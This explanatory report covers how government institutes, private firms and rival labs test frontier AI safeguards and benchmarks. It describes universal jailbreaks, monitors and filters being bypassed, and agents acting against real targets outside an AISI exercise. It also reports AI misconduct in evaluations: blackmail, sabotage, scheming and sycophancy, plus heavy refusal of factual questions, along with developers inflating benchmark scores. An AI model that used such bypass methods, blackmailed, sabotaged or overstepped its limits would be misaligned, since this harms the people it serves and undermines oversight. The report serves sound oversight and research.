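OpenAI and Anthropic described the arrangement in posts published on the same day in September 2025. These are the companies' own accounts, but the institutes referred readers to them. NIST, the US agency that houses CAISI, also credited CAISI's work with concrete security improvements.

Developers and institutes agree on a target before each test. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how UK AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. For Anthropic, both institutes attacked Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that watch conversations for jailbreaks. They tested several versions, before and after release.

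The developer then supplies versions of the system with some safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a range from unprotected models to fully protected ones, so that testers could develop an attack on a weakly protected version and refine it against stronger ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both provided "helpful-only" models, which do not refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also turned off selected safeguards and stopped banning the testers' accounts.

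Testers also receive material that no customer sees. Anthropic shared the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses, and detailed lists of prohibited requests with the criteria for judging answers. OpenAI shared its internal policy on biological misuse and prototypes of unreleased safeguards. During the tests, AISI could read the chain of thought of OpenAI's monitor, an AI model used to decide whether to block an answer. Anthropic let testers see the scores its filters gave each attempt.

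Developers' staff and the testers talk throughout testing. OpenAI's teams met AISI about once a week from May to August 2025 and built special configurations in response to its findings. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open at critical times. After each set of fixes, the testers attacked the safeguards again.

| Test | Weaknesses reported | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards, 2025 | More than a dozen detailed reports | Changes to the product, the enforcement of its rules and the training of its filters |
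| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Two security flaws | Both fixed within one business day |
| AISI and CAISI on Anthropic's filters, 2025 | Several kinds; no total published | Patches, and one redesign |
| AISI on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, 2026 | One universal jailbreak, after six hours of expert work | Several updates, which AISI could not fully check |
| AISI on GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in every round | Work on each one reported; AISI expected others |

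Most of the weaknesses Anthropic describes let someone disguise a harmful request or mislead the filters. The flaws in ChatGPT Agent were potentially more serious for ordinary users, because an attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

Removing safeguards carries its own risk, as an AISI capabilities test showed in July 2026. Shivam (2026), in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test*, reports that AISI ran seven models 122 times on a cybersecurity exercise, with live internet access and their cyber filters switched off. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real targets outside the exercise. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most of its testing about two months later, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring, as it explained in *Building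 a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Why testers take the layers apart

A developer usually protects a model with several layers of safeguards, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past all of them.

| Layer | What it does | How testers can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | Makes it refuse harmful requests | Switch off the filters |
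| Filters and monitors | Block harmful requests and answers | Attach them to a helpful-only model |
| Account enforcement | Flags and bans suspicious users | Leave bans off and count the flags |

In an invented example, one product's model refuses 60% of attacks and its filter catches 95% of the rest, while another product's model refuses 95% and its filter catches 60% of the rest. In both, 2% of attacks succeed, so someone who tests only the finished products will find them equally safe. But if a fault disables the filter, 40% of attacks will succeed against the first product and 5% against the second. The developers can't tell from the overall success rate that the first should work on its model's refusals and the second on its filter.

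In OpenAI's own search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test under the strongest jailbreak found, with blocking turned off. It scored 83.6% without any jailbreak, so the attack hardly reduced its ability, and the model's own refusals did very little to stop the attack. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened them. An evaluator who saw only the 10.0% result could not have known how heavily the product depended on the layers around the model.

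Testing the layers separately can also show whether they share a weakness. In the first invented product, suppose that the filter catches 95% of attacks when testers attach it to a helpful-only model. If the two layers failed independently, 2% of attacks would get past both. If 5% actually get past both, then every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the model, and the model's refusals add no protection. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6's refusals of biological misuse separately from its filters to make such shared failures less likely.

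But weaknesses can also lie between the layers, and only a test of the whole product will find them. AISI found faults in the configuration of OpenAI's products that let harmful material in or out without triggering any check. CAISI's team first thought the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were harmless because other protections stood in the way, but when it later combined them with another kind of attack, it succeeded about half the time.

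### What success with inside knowledge measures

Breaking through in six hours, as AISI did, would be harder for a criminal, who would have no policy documents, would not see why the filter had blocked an attempt, and would risk a ban with every failure. OpenAI says some of the failures AISI found in 2025 would have been much harder to reach without AISI's access and expertise. By the end of that work, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

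Suppose, again with invented numbers, that informed testers trigger 100 warnings while developing a jailbreak. With bans turned off, they lose no accounts. If OpenAI banned ordinary accounts after five warnings, an attacker who triggered as many would use up 20 accounts. An attacker who learned less from each failure and triggered ten times as many would need 200. The hours informed testers spend are therefore a poor guide to the hours, money and accounts an outsider would need.

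A developer can confirm a jailbreak by rerunning the attack, even if it briefed the testers beforehand. Those testers may misjudge how serious the answer is, but the briefing can't make them mistake a blocked answer for one that got through.

Developers also can't correct for testers' inside knowledge with a fixed adjustment to the result. Once someone shares a universal jailbreak, people with no skill can use it. Outside attackers may also have months to work, while a company's testers have weeks. To find out how hard it is for an outsider to discover such a jailbreak, a developer needs a team that has only the public product, with bans switched on.

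Comparisons over time are more useful than single figures if the testers' access stays the same. In the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, for certain kinds of malicious request. That figure would understate the improvement in safeguards if the testers had received better documents for the newer model, and overstate it if they had received worse ones, because some of the extra effort would then come from knowing less about the model.

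A similar doubt applies to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming firms found no jailbreak that met its severity criteria. OpenAI's internal searches, however, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company then added protections against them. Much of the internal work used the model's chain of thought and the private safeguard policies, which OpenAI acknowledges made discovery easier. The firms could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Private testers of GPT-5.6 had also seen the monitor's chain of thought, but the description of testers' access to Astra doesn't mention this. The firms' failure to find a severe jailbreak in Astra may reflect stronger safeguards, less access, or both.

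### Attackers who have only the public product

Open red-teaming lets anyone attack the public product, sometimes with a "bug bounty" paid for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic says its public bug bounties bring in many reports from people with varied skills, while expert teams find subtler problems that require deep technical knowledge. Outsiders also test the product as customers receive it, including any mistakes in the final set-up. They know less about the safeguards, but nobody has directed them towards the developer's concerns.

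Developers and these outsiders can find it hard to agree on what the outsiders have found. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company faced an allegation that someone had jailbroken the model with prompts alone, which Anthropic disputed, according to SecurityWeek. Fable 5 hands sensitive requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, so an outsider has to establish which model gave an alarming answer and whether Anthropic meant to block it. In controlled red-teaming, the two sides can settle both points before the test.

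Anthropic later published a list of the harms that Fable 5's filters are and are not designed to prevent, along with a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, the company says it is developing the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A shared scale would let a developer compare a report from a stranger with one from AISI. Outsiders should also have a say in the scale, because if companies alone decide what counts as severe, they can make their safeguards look better by changing the definition.

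### The developer chooses what to attack

Developers already have that power in controlled red-teaming. OpenAI chose and provided the malicious cyber requests that AISI used to test its jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on all of them, but if it had failed, readers would have learned only that those requests were well protected.

The result of a safeguard test can depend heavily on which harmful requests it covers. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow category of biological misuse, where the developer had invested in protection, and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. A report that covered only the biological category would make the model look about 30 times as hard to jailbreak as it was on the other requests.

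Still, there are good reasons to keep the scope narrow and start with the most severe harms. Help with a biological weapon could do far more damage than an offensive joke, a small team can't attack everything, and an agreed target gives the developer a result it can act on. But the published report should list what the testers left out, and the testers should supply some of the requests.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risk, tested GPT-6 Astra with requests it had classified itself as harmful or harmless. The protected model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Because SecureBio classified the requests, the test could reveal a disagreement with OpenAI's policy as well as a failure to enforce it. The harmless requests matter because a model could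 otherwise score perfectly by refusing everything.

Governments have also begun to influence who may test a model at all. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US extended its testing agreements to Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. But *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A developer may therefore lose its most experienced outside attackers for reasons unrelated to the model.

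### A fix may stop only the attack that testers reported

A developer can train a filter to block one jailbreak without fixing the underlying weakness. This would explain why AISI kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had dealt with earlier ones. Similar doubts apply to Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 after a jailbreak led to US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new filter blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only the known technique, so it doesn't show how well the filter would block a new one.

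Developers sometimes repair the underlying weakness. When government testers found a universal jailbreak that Anthropic's filters could not detect, Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of attack. To check whether such a repair has worked, testers need attacks that the developer did not use in making it. When OpenAI tested one layer of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacking model that had produced none of Astra's training data. Astra refused most attacks in the set, but OpenAI still controlled both the attacking model and the scoring.

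Two teams working independently can roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain by comparing what they find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses and the other finds 10. If six appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 of them, so about four remain. If only two appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60, and about 40 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy weaknesses, which makes their lists overlap more and lowers the estimate.

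OpenAI came close to having the data for this calculation with GPT-5.6, when four private firms tested the safeguards for more than a month and AISI ran its own rounds. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with all the firms' findings before launch, but not how many weaknesses each team found or how many of those other teams also found. Repairs between rounds would also complicate the calculation, since a team can't find a weakness that OpenAI has already fixed.

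### Testers who repair a system and then judge it

*How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* states AISI's two purposes: to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us," in a feature carried by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Testers who have spent months on repairs may want to believe the repairs worked. They may also search again where they succeeded before, and miss a weakness that a newcomer would try first. US weapons testing deals with a similar conflict by not letting contractors who helped develop a weapon set the criteria for judging it.

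So far, AISI's published verdicts don't look lenient. It has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. It concluded that OpenAI's biological safeguards had become much stronger in 2025, but a year later it reported success against GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing and predicted further successes. The British government funds AISI and has committed £360 million, so it doesn't need fees from the companies, but it still depends on them for access. Its summary of the GPT-5.6 work appeared in OpenAI's own document.

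Private firms have closer financial ties to developers than government institutes do. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, never makes payment depend on the result, and must approve what they publish. A firm that wants another contract may still be reluctant to embarrass the developer.

Replacing the testers every time would waste what they have learned. OpenAI values returning red-teamers because they know its policies and safeguards and can build on earlier attacks, and Anthropic says that long collaborations uncover more complex weaknesses. A developer can keep that benefit by leaving the experienced team on repairs and giving the final judgement to other people. One way to divide the work would be:

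| Team | What it receives | What its result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Repair team | Documents, separate layers, live feedback; bans off | Where the weaknesses are |
| Fresh informed team | The same access, but no part in the repairs | Whether the repairs withstand new attacks |
| Fresh uninformed team | The public product; bans on | How hard an outsider would find it |

An institute could supply both the repair team and the fresh informed team if the two teams reported to different managers and did not share notes until the end. An outside organisation would be more independent, but it would need time to learn the system. It should attack the system before reading the list of repaired weaknesses, as in staged disclosure.

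The final team also has to receive the version that the developer will release, as AISI's unfinished check of GPT-5.5 shows. OpenAI reported that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns, but AISI might still have found a way past its safeguards. A developer that wants to know before launch whether its safeguards will hold up has to finish them early enough for another round of testing, and be prepared to delay the release if the testers get past them again.

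## When the developer knows the test: FrontierMath, Chatbot Arena and an exchange between rivals

A developer has to see an attack on its safeguards before it can fix the weakness. But when evaluators measure a model's abilities or behaviour, the developer's knowledge of the test can make the result unreliable, even if nobody means to cheat.

### OpenAI paid for a mathematics test and owned the problems

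FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, most of which would take a specialist several hours. The research organisation Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 and kept the problems unpublished so that they would not appear in models' training data. The next month, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%.

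After criticism in January 2025, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions, apart from a held-out set that Epoch AI was still finishing. Epoch AI could test any company's model on the problems, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share them. Unlike its rivals, OpenAI could therefore study the problems while developing a model.

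Epoch AI's contract required it to get OpenAI's permission before naming the company publicly. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement but got it only in time for the o3 announcement in December. It then disclosed the partnership, but didn't explain until January who owned the problems or who could see them. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many of them didn't know.

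In a discussion of the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Another commenter told him to get that in writing. An OpenAI researcher denied that the company had used the problems in developing o3, but outsiders could not check the denial. A developer can also gain from a test without training on it. If it tries several versions of a model on the problems and releases the one that does best, the score will overstate the model's ability.

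### Why Epoch AI's own score for o3 was lower

On April 18, 2025, Epoch AI published its own test of the o3 model OpenAI had just released, which scored about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* cited the gap between this result and OpenAI's reported score as a reason to examine benchmarks more closely, but the gap had several innocent explanations.

OpenAI had said in December that its result of over 25% came from "aggressive" settings, which gave the model much more computing power for each problem. It had also published a lower figure that month that matched Epoch AI's later result, according to a TechCrunch report reprinted by BusinessGhana. Candid.Technology reported that, according to Wenda Zhou of OpenAI, the company had since made the model cheaper to run and more useful in general, so the public had received a different model from the one demonstrated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier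 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a better harness, and that it may have tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290.

The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If all 180 were also in the larger set of 290, those 45 answers would have earned 15.5% even if the model had failed every other problem. Computing power and the harness could easily account for the rest. The post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that a smaller model, o3-mini, scored 20% when it had eight tries at each problem and 32% when it could use a Python tool.

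Differences in set-up would produce a gap whether or not OpenAI had trained on the problems, so the gap is poor evidence either way. The held-out set, 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, allows a better check. If a model did much better on the other problems than on equally hard held-out ones, it might have learned the solutions in training.

But 50 problems can reveal only a large difference. If a model solved a quarter of them, the 95% confidence interval for its score would run from about 13% to 37%. If it had scored 35% on the problems with known solutions, chance could explain the difference. OpenAI would also have the questions, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them or train the model on similar ones, and the held-out set would not expose that.

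### What Epoch AI and OpenAI have changed

Epoch AI promised in 2025 to tell the public and future contributors about funding and access from the outset. Its page for the current version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI funded the test and has exclusive access to part of it. When xAI paid for a test of its model Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and would publish whatever it found.

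Epoch AI also owns its newer test outright. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the test launched in July 2026 and consists of problems that no mathematician has solved, so there are no solutions to leak. A program called a verifier checks each proposed answer. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, and Epoch AI has committed to grant access uniformly, though OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. A company with a verifier can try unlimited answers and might find a bug that accepts a wrong one, but a correct answer would be a mathematical discovery however the company arrived at it.

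OpenAI's launch-day scores still need outside checks. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) compared versions of the announcement for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's figure for Astra on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 rose from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published post. OpenAI also changed one of its scores for a rival model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% within a day. OpenAI said such adjustments were normal because it verifies results before publication, but some of the changes came after publication. It could also cite an independent score from the ARC Prize Foundation, which created ARC-AGI-3 and gave Astra 99.9% in a particular set-up. With o3, readers had waited four months for an independent score.

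### Choosing the best of many private scores

A developer that has never seen a test question can still inflate its score if it can take the test repeatedly and publish only the best result. This was the main complaint about Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. From these "battles" the site calculates a score for each model, taking account of how strong its opponents were. On this scale, the chance that a model with score A beats a model with score B is:

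1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead 52%.

Companies could also enter unreleased models under code names. Under LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the operators told the company its score privately and then removed the model, and a company could test several variants before choosing one to release. The version voters saw could also differ from the one the public got. In April 2025, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its Llama 4 entry to please human voters.

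Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. To trace the private entries, the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles from the site, including models' answers about their own identity. They found that Meta had 27 private variants on the site between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and that Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on a separate ranking for models that interpret images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Several of them disclosed that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

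Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200, but luck in the voting gives it 1,190 or 1,210 with equal probability. A single test gives 1,200 on average. If the company enters two identical copies and publishes the better result, it gets 1,190 only when both copies are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it gets 1,210. The average published score is then 1,205, five points above the model's true score.

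The inflation grows with the number of copies and the amount of luck in each score. The next table assumes that luck follows a bell curve, so a standard deviation of 10 points means a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

| Identical copies tested | Average inflation, standard deviation of 10 | Average inflation, standard deviation of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
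| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Their simulation of the effect is less informative. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another, and both figures depend on how much variation in scores the researchers assumed.

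### The operators' reply and the current rules

The site's operators, now called Arena, made that last objection. They estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which matches the table's last row if the standard deviation is 5. They said the gain disappears as new votes come in. They also denied having a secret policy or favouring large companies, saying that the rules had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for. By their count, Cohere had tested more unreleased models in 2025 than OpenAI or xAI.

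The operators also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was only noise. But a company that published only the higher score would still have gained four places through luck.

When the variants differ, new votes will tend to confirm that Arena's voters prefer the winner. The operators think it is good if the site helps companies find their best models. But the variant that voters like most may not be the best at other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of data from the site and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions drawn from the site. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the models' win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The operators objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would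 gain with human voters. It does show that a model can get much better at one kind of test without improving much elsewhere.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of October 2026, still allows multiple private variants, and a company can withdraw one before its score settles. But if a company releases a model that it tested privately, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct a score that was inflated by luck, provided the final score gives little weight to the old votes. If half the votes came from the private test, about half of the inflation would remain.

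Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 models had practically stopped appearing in battles, while the official list had 47. A company that wants to launch a model on Arena before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. This rule, which addresses the confusion over Llama 4, was already in the April 30, 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

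### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on August 27. The models were already public, so neither company could adjust them in response to the tests. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have interfered with the testing. They also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

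Both companies had developed their tests by working with their own models, so each evaluator knew one of the competitors much better than the other. This was a different problem from the one with FrontierMath.

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models overall. The general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks. All the models showed some sycophancy, though o3 showed less. Most of the evidence came from long conversations between an AI agent and each model, which another AI then scored. The scorer was a version of Claude but, like a blinded assessor in a medical trial, was not told which model it was judging unless the model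 named itself.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed a developer's standing instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy without web search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more questions and made more false statements. In tests of scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 schemed least often.

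Both companies warned readers against exact comparisons, and their reports show that familiarity with one's own models can bias a test in either direction.

| What the tester built around its own models | How this can affect the rival's result |
|---|---|
| Attacks that had worked on its own models | The rival looks safer, because nobody searched for its particular weaknesses |
| A harness that suits its own models | The rival looks less capable, and so less able to do harm |
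| A grader that recognises its own models' way of refusing | The rival looks less safe |

OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions is an example of the first. Human red-teamers had found conversations that made particular OpenAI models go wrong, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. Claude did better than o3, but OpenAI wrote that it had expected this because the examples targeted its own models. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail and leak scenarios around Claude's known faults, and it had to modify them before it could test o3 and o4-mini. In the modified version, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. Bowman and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with those for other models.

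Anthropic had trouble with its harness, a text-only system built for Claude in which models had to write out their requests to use tools in an unfamiliar format. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In a separate test of whether a model could secretly sabotage a task, Anthropic used the companies' normal tool formats but could not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. Claude was much better at sabotage than OpenAI's models, and Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to these technical limits. Advice from OpenAI on the harness, of the kind METR later received, might have made OpenAI's models look more dangerous.

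OpenAI's automatic grader made errors in one jailbreak test. One prompt came from a landlord who disliked babies, old people and disabled people and wanted to keep them out without breaking the law. Claude Sonnet 4 refused, and the grader counted this as a success. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and told the landlord to apply them equally to everyone, which the grader counted as a failure. After reading many such cases, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models on that test. They might have missed this if they had published only the automatic scores.

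The exchange was useful mainly for finding behaviour that each company's own tests might have missed. OpenAI singled out Anthropic's scenarios on whistleblowing and on models' spiritual or bizarre behaviour. It also called for more standardised testing software, and thought government institutes were well placed to work on this. Both companies reported that models they released after the tests did better on some of the problems found.

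Anthropic expected such exchanges to remain a small part of its testing, because they require expertise in unfamiliar models and a lot of coordination. It preferred to publish its testing tools. Outsiders can then run them on any model, and a developer who knows its own model well can supply a suitable harness. But every developer can also see what the tests measure and train its models accordingly.

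### Why evaluators need privacy from developers

A developer usually asks evaluators to protect the developer's secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators have secrets too, and that proposals for outside testing have mostly neglected them. An evaluator may want to hide its test questions to keep them out of training data, and its methods and scoring rules so that the developer can't tailor its system to them. Questions about subjects such as cyberattacks may also be dangerous if they leak.

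They define a mutual privacy problem as one in which the model's owner and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may need to examine training data that the owner wants to hide. The owner may want to watch the evaluator's work to check that it follows the agreed rules, which would reveal the test questions.

Bucknall and colleagues use Volkswagen as a warning. Its cars contained software that recognised the official US emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and changed how the emission controls worked outside the test. Volkswagen could match those signs so precisely because it knew the test procedure. An AI developer would not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is happening and runs the model on its own servers. Bucknall and colleagues don't accuse any AI company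 of doing this, but an evaluator using a company's API has little protection against it.

The evaluator also cannot tell whether the company keeps a copy of the questions. Some companies offer certain customers "zero data retention", which means promising not to store what those customers send, but the customers have no clear way to verify it. The makers of an earlier ARC-AGI test therefore tested o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and did not send their fully private set through OpenAI's API.

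### Ways to keep a test private, and what they cost

One solution is a trusted intermediary who can see both sides' secrets and tells each side only what it needs to know. The intermediary could, for example, search the developer's training data for the test questions, which otherwise requires one side to show its secrets to the other. This needs no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary to be secure and impartial.

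Cryptography might reduce the need for trust. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Researchers have used such proofs to let a developer show that an audit's results are correct while hiding the model. But Bucknall and colleagues knew of no way for a company to prove to an evaluator that it was not recording requests to its API.

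A third possibility is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that can run a program on data without exposing either to the machine's owner. An early demonstration protected both the model's weights and the evaluator's test, but it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator and worked only for fixed sets of questions. It would therefore not have been enough for an investigation like the auditing games, where evaluators change their questions as they learn more.

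Evaluators can protect a test more easily when a model is open-weight, because they can run the model on servers its developer doesn't control, but this too has a drawback. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers to keep the FrontierMath problems secure. The model did as well there on public tests as on DeepSeek's own servers, but so many requests failed that Epoch AI used a random sample of only 100 problems. With 100 problems instead of 290, the margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide.

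Secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. If more people had seen the problems, they might have caught some of the errors sooner. To address this kind of objection, Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an outside body could accredit evaluators, or that evaluators could be more open about tests on less sensitive subjects.

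The other main objection is that developers can help only if they know what evaluators are doing. Anthropic made this point after METR's early test of Claude. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators more access and information instead, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows. This works for facts about training and for written guides to a harness, but less well when something breaks and an engineer needs to see the failed request.

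A small set of practice questions would solve much of that problem. FrontierMath has 12 public problems, which a developer's engineers can use to check the harness and trace faults while the rest stay private. The developer's servers can also record the time, length and error code of each request without storing its text. Neither measure proves that the developer isn't keeping the private questions. An evaluator who has to use the developer's API should therefore treat those questions as exposed after the first test and write new ones for the next model.

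## Outside reviews of Anthropic's own risk reports

An evaluator can also review a developer's written argument that its models are safe. In such a review, the evaluator has no secret test to protect but depends on the developer for most of the evidence. Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Anthropic therefore shows more to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

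METR's *Updates* lists five of these reviews.

| Review | Subject | What METR received beyond the public report | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal review, test data, written answers, one interview | Low, though Anthropic was overconfident in places |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five withheld passages, draft internal review, written answers | Very low, though several supporting claims were weak |
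| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Nonpublic supplement with an internal review | Very low, but Anthropic's evidence did not establish this |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in models as of July 2026 | The internal version of the report | Low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
| November 2026 | Automated research by models as of July 2026 | Private version of the report, extensive internal data, about 15 interviews | Low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |

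METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk every time, but often for different reasons. A reader who looks only at the verdicts will therefore miss most of what METR found.

### The first review and what it changed

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's safety policy. They defined sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. They considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model putting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. For all nine, they claimed that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

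METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the access Anthropic gave its reviewers. On August 20, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the draft report, with its planned redactions. It also shared a critique by its stress-testing team, samples of test data, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 had not crossed a danger threshold for autonomy. METR could question staff in a shared chat channel and could talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of the model.

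METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist like the one OpenAI had answered for GPT-5. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, so the model had little incentive to disguise it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

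The first answer could have been an honest mistake, and METR could not have found the mistake by testing the model. A written assurance is therefore more useful when the reviewer can ask how the developer knows it is true. METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. A single interview might expose a falsehood that most staff would recognise, but not one about something only a few people know.

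An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems with the report and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant problems and nine minor ones, some of them new, so more than half of the original problems were gone. This is good evidence that the exchange improved the report, but not that it made the models safer, because a developer can resolve an objection by finding better evidence, rewording a claim or dropping it.

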